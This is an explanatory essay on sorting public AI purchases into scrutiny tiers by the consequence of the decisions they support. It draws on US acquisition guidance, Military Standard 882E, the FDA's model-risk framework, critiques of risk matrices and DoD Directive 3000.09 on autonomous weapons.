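# Matching the scrutiny of AI purchases to the consequence of the decisions they support

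## Why buyers sort AI purchases by consequence

Public bodies buy artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks whose consequences differ widely. Supply depots use it to forecast demand for spare parts, personnel offices to rank applicants, and armed forces to propose targets. Someone must test and approve each system before anyone relies on it, and the buyer must decide how much testing it needs and how senior the approver should be. One way to decide is to sort purchases into tiers, where all purchases in a tier must meet the same requirements. A buyer who tiers by consequence assigns each purchase according to the harm that would result if the decision the system supports went wrong.

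The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 US agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times the number for 2023. The agencies marked 445 of these as "high-impact", the government's label for uses that significantly affect rights or safety. The list excludes the Defense Department and national security work. Among fully deployed systems for which agencies explained the origin, contractors had a part in 72%, so much of the scrutiny of working systems has to happen through the purchasing process.

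### From a stated need to an accepted system

GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, divides a purchase into pre-award, award and post-award phases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Vought, the president's budget director, gives federal agencies instructions for buying AI in each phase. The instructions don't cover the intelligence agencies or AI bought for national security systems.

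When a personnel office wants software to rank job applicants, for example, it acts as the programme office. It is responsible for defining the need, describes what the software has to achieve, and will have to deal with the results. The agency convenes a team with knowledge of purchasing, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, law and data, which lists the risks and uses it can foresee. Before anyone has chosen a product, Vought requires a first judgement on whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. The team then studies the market and, where it can, asks vendors for demonstrations in realistic conditions, including any peculiarities of the agency's own network.

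Next, the contracting officer, who has legal authority to commit the government to a contract, issues a solicitation inviting offers. It should tell vendors whether the agency expects a high-impact use and what documentation they must provide. Testers try out the products, legal reviewers check the planned use against privacy and discrimination law, and the team looks for any new risks the proposals introduce. After the award, an approving official decides whether the system may run on live work. US agencies require one such approval, the authorisation to operate, for information security; the tier determines what else the purchase needs. The buyer accepts the system when it meets the terms of the contract, then monitors it until the contract closes.

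The buyer has the most leverage before signing, which is also when it knows least. A tester who needs access to the vendor's system in year two can insist on it only if the contracting officer wrote that right into the contract in year one. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's risk framework, warns that measuring risk early in a system's life may give a different result from measuring it later. The buyer's first decision about a system's tier is therefore provisional, and it seems sensible to write contracts that allow for it to be wrong.

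Real purchases also depart from the sequence. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies and found that vendors sometimes introduced an AI capability when the agency had stated no requirement for one. In those cases nobody has written down the decision the system will support, and the tier depends on that decision. Officials also told GAO that they buy AI as a service, with the vendor supplying outputs on an ongoing basis. Acceptance is then less of a single event, because the vendor may change the model long after the buyer has accepted the service.

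### What assurance means

Assurance is the evidence, testing, review and contract rights that justify relying on a system for a stated use, so the same language model may have ample assurance for summarising maintenance logs and none for summarising reports on an enemy's intentions.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in defence and intelligence, breaks the idea into four properties. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance when circumstances vary, including outside the intended ones. Steerability means people can shape the system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives. Controllability means they can monitor what it does and take corrective action. A parts forecaster may be reliable in peacetime but lack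 robustness, because a war changes which parts wear out.

Testing can help assess all four, but a system could pass every test and still fall short on another part of assurance. The White House also wants contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially alter a system that forces depend on.

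For civilian purchases, Vought adds that when an agency evaluates a system independently, it must use data that it has defined itself, that the vendor should not be able to see, and that resemble the data of actual use as closely as possible. Presumably this is because a vendor who has seen the test data can tune the product to them, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the product will handle future applicants. NIST points out that evaluating a system meant to assist or replace human judgement also requires a baseline for how well people did the task before, and that such baselines are difficult to set up because machines do the same work differently.

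All of this takes working days from people with scarce skills, which is where the question of tiers starts to bite.

### Five purchases

Consequence is the harm that follows if the decision is wrong, judged by how severe and reversible it is, how many people it reaches and how much time is left to correct it. Influence is how far the system's output determines the decision, from cases where it is one input among many to cases where the system acts without a person. Five invented but realistic purchases show how consequence and influence combine.

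| Purchase | Decision it supports | What a wrong answer does |
|---|---|---|
| A. Spare-parts demand forecaster | How many of each part to order, and where to keep them | Money sits in surplus stock, or a missing part keeps an aircraft on the ground until the next delivery |
| B. Tool that ranks job or promotion candidates | Whom to interview, hire or promote | A qualified person loses a post, usually without learning why; a consistent error shuts out a whole group |
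| C. Intelligence-report summariser | What an analyst or commander takes to be true, and acts on | A warning drops out, or a source's guess reappears as fact |
| D. Tool that proposes and ranks targets for human approval | Which people or places to attack | Forces kill civilians or their own side |
| E. Loitering munition able to choose targets within an area | What to hit, and when, after an operator has launched it | The same as D, possibly with nobody in a position to stop it |

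A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. The other four purchases are decision-support systems, which inform, rank or recommend while a person formally decides. Purchase D has a close counterpart in current policy. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets.

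Even when a person formally makes the decision, a system's influence on it can be small or large. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes REACH VET, a programme in which the US veterans' health service uses predictive models to find veterans at elevated risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. A clinician can notice when the model flags someone wrongly, but if the model misses someone in danger, nobody may be prompted to call. The model therefore has modest influence over the people it flags and a great deal over those it leaves out. The same is true of the applicant in two-hundredth place under purchase B and the sentence that purchase C leaves out of the summary. A commander could open the original reports, but the headquarters bought a summariser because nobody has time to read them.

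With D, the worst error runs in the opposite direction, because the harm comes when the tool proposes a bad target and a person approves it. The tool's influence depends on how much time and information the approver has. An approver with an hour and the original imagery can reject a bad proposal, but one with a minute and only the tool's display is mostly confirming what the tool proposed.

It can also be hard to judge whether an error is reversible. Langevin's other example is WISeR, a plan to test whether AI and other technologies can speed up prior authorisation in Medicare, the US health insurance scheme mainly for older people. A wrongly flagged treatment can still go ahead after a challenge, so the error looks correctable, but the delay itself may harm a very ill patient. Decisions outside warfare and medicine can have grave consequences too. Brookings cites government failures in the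 Netherlands and Australia that caused serious financial and psychological hardship, and the Dutch one contributed to the fall of a government.

### Why one level of scrutiny fails

Suppose an office has 600 reviewer-days a year and 60 AI purchases to review, six of which resemble D or E. (The figures are made up, but the proportions are not far-fetched.) If the office treats every purchase equally, each gets ten days, and 540 of the 600 days go to the 54 less dangerous systems. If a proper examination of a targeting tool takes 60 days, each of the six dangerous purchases gets a sixth of the time it needs. Giving every purchase 60 days would take 3,600 days, or six years of the office's time. But if the office spends 60 days on only the six dangerous purchases, it stays within its budget and has 240 days left, a little over four for each of the others.

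NIST makes the same case in general terms. Its definition of risk combines an event's likelihood with the severity of its consequences. It argues that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt wastes scarce resources. It calls for the most thorough process where risks are highest. Vought likewise tells agencies to match time and resources to complexity and risk, and exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

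Reviewers are scarce. Of more than 56,000 technical jobs that the US government has advertised since 2016, Brookings counted a little over 1,600 that mentioned AI capabilities. It counted only 160 full-time posts requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. Some officials told GAO that they struggled to get data scientists and similar experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. Heavy requirements for every purchase also invite political opposition. The White House memorandum blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI, and requiring as much scrutiny for a parts forecast as for a weapon strengthens that complaint.

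Some objections to sorting are fair. It takes effort, and mistakes can go unnoticed, because a dangerous system placed in a low tier escapes the examination that would have exposed the error. NIST cautions that an inability to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low, so buyers cannot justify a light check by saying they don't know the risk. A uniform rule also leaves less to discretion. Langevin worries that US agencies now build their own procedures with very unequal resources, and cites a small agency that supervises offenders, whose governance body was still working out its process for high-impact uses.

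These seem to me to be problems with any system that relies on judgement, and they are better reasons for a minimum check on every purchase and a second look at the sorting than for equal scrutiny. Supporters of tiers face a harder problem. By Brookings' count, more than 85% of the high-impact uses that US agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about risk measures. The missing entries don't prove that the agencies skipped the tests, but they do show that labelling a use as high-impact was not enough to get the paperwork done. An office that sorts its purchases by consequence still needs enough reviewers to examine the serious ones.

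### Price, data and technology as rival ways to sort

Price can be a poor guide to how closely an AI purchase should be examined, because it reflects what the treasury stands to lose if the product is worthless, and a bad decision often harms other people. It is still the most familiar way to sort purchases, and larger contracts commonly bring more formal competition and more senior signatures. Imagine that the parts forecaster (A) costs 20 million dollars because it covers a whole fleet, while the personnel office rents its ranking tool (B) for a few thousand a year. Sorting by price would send A to the senior board and let B through on a manager's signature. Sorting by consequence would reverse the order, at least if ordinary stock controls catch a bad forecast, because people can lose their livelihoods because of B and few of them will ever find out.

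Sorting by data sensitivity ranks tools by the harm that a leak could cause. A tool that files personnel medical records would rank high, although a misfiled record caught the same day takes a clerk only a few minutes to fix. A version of the targeting tool (D) that uses commercially available satellite pictures would rank low. NIST suggests that sensitive training data may justify higher initial priority, and that non-sensitive training data, such as data from the physical environment, may justify lower priority. But it limits the lower priority to systems that interact only with other computers, gives separate weight to outputs that affect people, and notes that even systems with no human users can have downstream effects on safety. Taken as a whole, NIST's guidance would not give the targeting tool low priority.

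Sorting AI purchases by technology separates them in the wrong place, though it is perhaps the most attractive rule because a buyer can read the technology off the product description. The same language model can draft meeting invitations and serve as the intelligence summariser (C), and a technology rule would put both uses in the same tier. It would also put a candidate-ranking tool built on a simple points formula below one built on a neural network, even if the two reject the same applicants. Technology does affect how to test a tool, since an opaque model is harder to examine than a formula, and price and data sensitivity remain good reasons for financial and security controls. But a buyer cannot tell from any of the three what depends on the tool's answer.

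### Three schemes with different purposes

Three published schemes for sorting AI systems are relevant to these purchases. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires named senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapon systems before development and again before fielding. The EU AI Act regulates a market, and its heaviest duties for permitted systems apply to uses it legally classes as "high-risk". NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance that leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, although US agencies must also apply the separate, binding high-impact test. A buyer who adopts a tier from any of these schemes is relying on a category designed for that scheme's purpose, and a system can fall outside a weapons directive or a market regulation for reasons that have little to do with how much harm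 its errors would cause.

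## Describing the decision and scoring its consequence

Because one product can do both harmless and dangerous work, each use is scored separately, according to the decision it supports, its users and its setting. For example, a staff college might use the intelligence summariser (purchase C) to prepare reading lists, while a headquarters uses it under the same licence to brief its commander. These uses belong in different tiers, and a contract that covers both has to meet the stricter requirements.

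### Writing the decision statement

The file on any purchase should open with a decision statement, a single paragraph on who decides what, with what other information, how fast, and who can reverse the decision. The programme office can write it before anyone has chosen a product. For the targeting tool (purchase D) it might read:

> The fires officer at a brigade headquarters decides which vehicles and buildings to attack. The tool ranks candidates from drone video and intercepted signals, and shows a score and one image for each. The officer has about a minute per candidate and can call up the full video, but rarely has time to watch it. The commander can cancel a strike until the crew releases the weapon, usually within ten minutes, after which nobody can reverse it.

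The most useful words here are "about a minute" and "rarely". The reviewer needs to know how long people will have on a busy day, even if the written procedure allows the officer an hour. The statement should also cover what the tool never shows, so for the tool that ranks candidates (purchase B), it should record whether anybody reads the applications below the cut-off.

Purchase B probably needs separate statements for hiring and promotion, because an employee who misses a promotion can ask colleagues what happened and file a grievance, while most rejected outside applicants cannot. If a vendor adds an AI feature that nobody asked for, as GAO found in some purchases, the office should either write a statement for that feature or leave it off.

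Once the reviewer has the statement, they score consequence and influence separately, then combine the two scores. Weapons engineers and drug regulators have each published a method for this.

### Severity and control in Military Standard 882E

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (Military Standard 882E, 2012) is a general method for finding and reducing hazards in military equipment. It covers mishaps, which are unintended deaths, injuries, illnesses, and damage to property or the environment. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a mishap with its probability. For software, they combine severity with the degree of control the software exercises. The department considers probability too hard to establish for software because engineers can't work out the failure rate of a single function from historical data.

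Severity has four categories, and any one entry in a row is enough to place a mishap there.

| Severity | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
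| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The software falls into one of five control categories. In a table of control categories against severity levels, each cell gives a software criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

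| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: the software acts, and nobody can reliably step in to prevent the mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: the software acts but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or it displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: a person must complete the command, or the software informs a critical decision, and redundant, independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
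| 4. Influential: the software informs an operator's decision, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact: the software neither controls nor informs anything that matters for safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Semi-autonomous" has a different meaning here than in Directive 3000.09, where it describes a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected.

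Each index value has a minimum set of "level of rigor" tasks. At index 4, the programme must carry out safety-specific testing. At index 3, that testing must be in-depth, and engineers must also analyse the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. Index 5 requires no further safety work once safety engineers have assessed the software and found that it has no bearing on safety.

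A programme manager who skips the tasks for index 1 has to record the software's contribution to risk as "high", then either pay for the tasks or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. For skipped tasks at index 2, 3 or 4, the manager records the contribution as "serious", "medium" or "low" respectively. A buyer could usefully copy this rule, because it treats missing evidence as a risk that a named person has to accept.

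The standard remains in use, and the Air Force (2026) cites it in a safety supplement from May. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the amendments of September 2023. They added civilian harm to the definitions but did not change the tables. DeLuca, a Pentagon engineering director, reports that a working group has since identified 62 gaps in the standard, and describes a possible new edition.

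Green noted in a 2023 briefing that the standard had no guidance on machine learning. Reading a neural network's code is little help in predicting its behaviour, which comes mostly from numbers the network learned in training. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to how much work a use deserves, but a weaker guide to what that work should be. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) sets out fourteen level-of-rigour tasks for AI from the Navy's perspective.

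### Influence and consequence in the FDA framework

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines in the United States. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) gives draft, non-binding advice to companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The first two of its seven steps amount to a decision statement. The company defines the "question of interest", meaning the decision or concern that the model addresses. It then defines the "context of use", which covers what the model does, how people will use its output and what other evidence they will have.

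In the third step, the company assesses model risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the adverse outcome would be if the decision were wrong. In the remaining steps, the company plans tests in proportion to the risk, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

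These ideas come from ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for judging computer models of medical devices. The standard was designed for physics-based models, and the FDA adopted its high-level concepts without claiming that its detailed tests would suit AI.

The FDA works through two invented cases. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials spent 24 hours under observation in a clinic after each dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would be sent home. Influence is high because the model alone determines who leaves, and consequence is high because someone could have the reaction far from treatment. The model risk is therefore high. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI camera system checks how full each one is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence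 is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch by other means, so the influence is low and the model risk is medium.

The FDA tells companies to judge decision consequence without regard to how they use the model, so in the case of Drug B, batch sampling lowers the model's influence but not the decision's consequence. Without that rule, a reviewer could count the same human check twice, first as making harm less likely and then as making the tool less influential. In public purchasing, it seems sensible to divide safeguards by timing, counting checks before the decision, such as a second reader, under influence and remedies after it, such as an appeal, under consequence.

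The advice was still a draft in 2026, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. In January, the FDA and its European counterpart issued ten joint principles that also take a risk-based approach (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). By July, high-level turnover at the FDA had left the pace of its AI plans uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* Buyers can still use the method, but they can't cite it as settled policy.

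### Scoring the five purchases

The scores below are illustrative. Those for purchase D are based on the decision statement above, and those for purchase C on the assumption that urgent warnings also reach the commander by a separate channel and that a second headquarters reads the same reports. The middle column follows Military Standard 882E as written. The last column also includes two harms that the standard leaves out: the loss of a livelihood, scored as critical, and the loss of equipment on which people's lives depend, scored by what happens to those people.

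| Purchase | Index as written | Index with the added harms |
|---|---|---|
| A. Spare-parts forecaster | 5 (no mishap, category 5) | 3 (catastrophic, category 4) |
| B. Candidate-ranking tool | 5 (no mishap, category 5) | 2 (critical, category 2) |
| C. Intelligence summariser | 2 (catastrophic, category 3) | 2 |
| D. Targeting tool | 1 (catastrophic, category 2) | 1 |
| E. Loitering munition | 1 (catastrophic, category 1) | 1 |

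Under the standard as written, A and B get index 5 because neither an idle aircraft nor an unfair rejection is a mishap. That isn't a flaw in a standard meant to prevent accidents, but a buyer who applied it to every purchase would not scrutinize the ranking tool at all. In the last column, B is in category 2 because the tool effectively rejects applicants whose applications nobody reads, though it leaves some time for an appeal. The Pentagon lets its components tailor the severity definitions with formal approval, but a civilian buyer would have to write its own.

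The 2023 amendments make it hard to exclude D from the catastrophic category on the grounds that a deliberate strike on the wrong building isn't an unintended mishap. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reproduces the new definition of civilian harm, which includes deaths and injuries from military operations and, where practicable, harm to the essential services that civilians depend on.

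Suppose someone changes only D's influence rating. The tool still proposes people and places to attack, and the severity stays catastrophic.

| Control category given to D | Index | Analysis required, besides testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code |
| 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture, design |
| 4 | 3 | Requirements, architecture |
| 5 | 5 | None, and no safety testing either |

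Moving from category 2 to category 4 removes half of the required analysis. An officer's approval of every target, which would be the argument for such a move, is not enough even to meet the definition of category 3. That category requires redundant, independent safeguards for each hazard as well as a person who completes the command, and an officer who sees only the tool's own display is not an independent safeguard. A reviewer can therefore reject category 3 here on the wording alone, although research on whether human review works is also relevant.

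Category 4 is even harder to justify. It covers "safety-related" information, a term the Department of Defense reserves for marginal and negligible harm, even though that row of the matrix has a cell for catastrophic harm. On a strict reading, a targeting tool can't be classed as influential. On the same reading, the parts forecaster would move up to category 3 and index 2 if lives depended on the aircraft.

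### Multiplying the factors or taking the worst

Many organisations score consequence and influence from 1 to 4 and multiply the two scores. Suppose a reviewer accepts the claim that the targeting tool merely informs, and gives it 4 for consequence and 1 for influence, for a product of 4. A tool that books meeting rooms without human involvement gets 1 for consequence and 4 for influence, so its product is also 4. Using the higher of the two scores instead doesn't help, because both tools still get 4, and the room-booking tool now ranks level with the loitering munition.

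A lookup table like the one in Military Standard 882E avoids this because each cell can be set separately. Catastrophic harm never falls below index 3 unless the software has no safety impact at all, and negligible harm never rises above index 4. That asymmetry seems right for public buyers. Influence is easy to misjudge because it depends on how busy people will behave, so a mistake about it shouldn't be able to cancel out a death in the score. Canada's federal government instead adds up points from a questionnaire.

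Scoring consequence involves a similar choice, because the reviewer has to combine severity with reversibility, the number of people affected and time. Averaging the four is dangerous, because a decision that kills one person would get a low mark for the number affected and come out as moderate. Taking the worst mark makes scores too high, since even trivial errors can be irreversible. Starting with severity and adjusting it for the other three works better. For a hiring error, the reviewer would ask what loss remains after any appeal that an applicant could realistically win in time.

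### Leaving the failure rate out

The score leaves out likelihood, which is part of NIST's definition of risk, because the buyer doesn't know the tool's failure rate when setting the tier. If the rate were known, a tool that fails once in a million uses would surely need less attention than one that fails every day.

Confirming that failures are rare takes more work than people tend to expect. Suppose a vendor claims the targeting tool misidentifies fewer than one object in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops to 5% at about 3,000 trials. The buyer would therefore need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error to support the claim with 95% confidence, and more if any errors occurred. The tier is supposed to determine whether the buyer should pay for that much testing, so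 a buyer who lowers the tier on the grounds that failures are rare has assumed the result of a test that the lower tier may not require.

The FDA includes the probability that the adverse outcome would occur in decision consequence. For Drug A, doctors may know from earlier trials how often the reaction happens and how often it kills, whether or not anyone uses AI. A buyer can use figures like these from the start. The buyer should consider the model's own error rate only after the tests are done, when it helps the approving official decide whether to accept the system. Under Military Standard 882E, engineers likewise complete the tasks for the index before the results are used in the risk assessment.

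### Small harms to many people, and dull tools

Military Standard 882E bases severity mostly on the worst injury and gives little weight to how many people suffer it. One death and a thousand deaths are both rated catastrophic. Suppose a payroll tool underpays 100,000 soldiers by $60 each. Each soldier's loss would be rated negligible, but the total is $6 million, which would be rated critical if the standard counted lost wages. Its definition of monetary loss doesn't mention them.

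Adding up losses across everyone affected can give results few people would accept. The catastrophic category begins at either one death or $10 million, so a buyer who summed losses would treat ten million people losing a dollar each as equal to one person dying. But the number of people affected still matters, especially with software. Hiring panels differ in their prejudices, so an applicant whom one panel rejects may do well with another, whereas a single model repeats the same mistake everywhere it is used.

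A workable compromise is to score the harm to the worst-affected person, then raise the score by one category if the same error could affect more than a set number of people before anyone notices. If the ranking tool handles 500 applications a day and the office audits it every 90 working days, it could process as many as 45,000 applications between audits. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but the office should at least choose it before someone wants to rush a purchase through.

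Mundane tools raise a different problem, because the harm may come several steps after the decision. Suppose the parts forecaster serves a fleet of ten rescue helicopters and underestimates demand for a gearbox seal that takes nine months to obtain. By winter six of the helicopters are grounded, and a crew at sea waits too long for help. Military Standard 882E counts costs such as repair, replacement, clean-up and fines as monetary loss. It doesn't list the cost of equipment that is intact but unavailable, so the six grounded helicopters would count as no monetary loss.

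The reviewer should ask what happens next, and who is waiting for it, until the answer stops getting worse. With enough imagination, even a trivial purchase can be linked to a disaster, so the reviewer needs a place to stop. A good place to stop is the first point at which another person, with independent information and enough time, would catch the error. If a stock controller checks every forecast against maintenance records each month and can borrow seals from another base, the chain ends there and the forecaster belongs in a low tier. If the forecaster replaced the stock controller, the reviewer should keep going.

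### Whether a matrix can rank risks correctly

All these methods use ordinal scales, whose categories have an order but no fixed distance between them. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions, even though standards such as Military Standard 882C, a predecessor of 882E, had encouraged their spread. His main criticism is that a matrix can rank risks wrongly. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) plainly explains his argument against the common belief that the coloured cells reflect an underlying numerical ranking.

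The hardware matrix in Military Standard 882E, used with the example probability bands in its appendix, can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A hazard with a loss of $10 million and a probability of two in a million is classed as catastrophic and "remote", so the matrix rates its risk serious. A hazard with a loss of $900,000 and a probability of nine in 1,000 is classed as marginal and "occasional", so the matrix rates its risk medium. But the expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, is $20 for the first hazard and $8,100 for the second. The ranking is wrong partly because the remote band stretches from one in a million to one in 1,000. Such errors are most likely when severe mishaps are rare and mild ones common, a pattern that decades of safety work tend to produce.

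*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) concludes that organisations should switch to fully quantitative assessment, using ranges and probability distributions instead of categories. This is good advice for the parts forecaster, because a supply depot has years of demand data and can put a price on a late part. For the targeting tool, nobody has the numbers this method requires when the buyer must set the tier.

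Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner who defends matrices, argues that they give some consistency, focus decision-makers on the highest priorities and provoke discussion that is sometimes worth more than the rating. He accepts that people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading results with them. Elsewhere, he replies that Cox's findings are mostly valid within the scope of the study, but that studying a poorly defined matrix without the inputs people give it doesn't show how matrices perform in practice. This is a fair point about the evidence, but it doesn't remove the arithmetic problem.

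The critique is less serious for tiering than for ranking individual hazards. The software matrix has no probability axis, so the error above can't arise in it, and a tier only has to determine roughly how much scrutiny to apply. A use on the border between index 2 and index 3 may get somewhat too much or too little analysis, which is tolerable if the reviewer can revisit the score. The index can't order purchases within a tier, however. D and E both get index 1, as would a system that endangers one technician and a system that endangers a city. A reviewer with several purchases in the same tier and too little time has to compare the decision statements themselves.

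## The Pentagon's approval gate for autonomous weapons

Military Standard 882E gives the targeting tool (purchase D) and the loitering munition (purchase E) the same index, but the Pentagon can put them through different approval processes. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon that can choose its own targets generally needs senior review, a two-stage approval by top officials. Most other weapons go through ordinary acquisition. Michael Horowitz, the official who handled the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements and prohibits no particular weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also corrects the many news reports that have taken the directive, first issued in 2012, for a ban on autonomous weapons.

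### The questions a programme office has to answer

The programme office first has to establish whether it is buying a weapon system. The parts forecaster, the candidate-ranking tool and the intelligence summariser (purchases A to C) are not weapons, so the approval gate does not apply to them. On the usual reading, it also does not apply to software that only proposes targets, such as purchase D.

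The Department of Defense also excludes some types of equipment from the directive: cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by wire. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz said cyber capabilities were excluded because other policies already govern them. There may be similar reasons for the other exclusions, but the list has little to do with harm, since it includes mines even though nobody chooses who steps on them.

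For the remaining systems, the office asks whether the weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If it can, it is an autonomous weapon system, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, time the shot and home in by itself, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

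A lot therefore depends on how loosely an operator may select targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bounded a group must be. This slightly overstates the problem, since the directive's glossary expressly rules out general classes and types of target. But the article gives a good example of a hard case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one. Under the directive, a weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended has to break off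 or get more input from the operator, so the cautious design is to have the drones request that input before they pursue the scattered tanks.

Finally, the office checks four exemptions from senior review. (The examples in the table are illustrative.)

| Exempt weapon | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | It has no mode in which anyone intends it to work autonomously | A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has picked |
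| Supervised weapon for local defence | It attacks equipment, to stop an attack that is very fast or arrives in overwhelming numbers, and protects a staffed base or a crewed vehicle | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
| Supervised weapon that defends crewless vehicles | It attacks equipment, and the vehicles or vessels it defends are on operational deployment | A drone that guards an uncrewed boat |
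| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon | It acts only against equipment | A microwave device that stalls an engine |

"Supervised" here means that an operator can intervene to end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive uses "materiel" to mean equipment, which can have people inside it.

### Who approves, and what they check

A weapon that fits none of the exemptions needs approval from three officials before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B in the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review in others. Fielding covers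 any operational use, so a prototype taken to war needs the same approval as a finished product.

The Department of Defense requires both reviews for a weapon that it develops and then fields. An office that buys a finished munition therefore seems to face only the fielding review. The officials would then first see the weapon when design changes are expensive, so the office would do well to request the manufacturer's development evidence in the solicitation.

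Before development, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They check that the weapon will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that it should stay within the intended area and time, and that its design and planned use account for the risk to people and things that are not targets. They also look for a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they want results from tests under realistic conditions, with an enemy trying to interfere, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its data, use or surroundings that could make it fail.

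"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. A 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls the term flexible and expects the right level of judgement to vary between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. The judgement can also come well before the attack. A commander who decides where, when and why to release a munition may have exercised enough judgement without controlling the munition by hand. Reviewing officials therefore have considerable discretion, so the written record of how they used it is important to anyone who later wants to buy a variant.

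A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, target types or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". Adding an autonomous mode to an existing non-autonomous weapon also requires a new senior review, unless an exemption covers that mode.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. Testing and legal review are separate duties and still apply. The directive neither defines urgency nor limits how long a waiver lasts. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver and give the reason, a description of the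 weapon and the expected duration.

### Duties that apply without senior review

Weapons exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements. The Department of Defense requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers to undergo hardware and software verification, which checks that engineers built what the specification called for. It also requires realistic testing against an adversary who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when the parts of the system work together. When the software changes after the first operational tests, they must confirm that the change hasn't weakened any critical safety feature.

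The operator's display must be readily understandable to a trained person, show the system's status, and make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the weapon will. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Lawyers must review the purchase or modification for consistency with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The armed services must also train operators and follow Military Standard 882E for system safety, so a semi-autonomous missile still gets a software criticality index and the analysis that goes with it.

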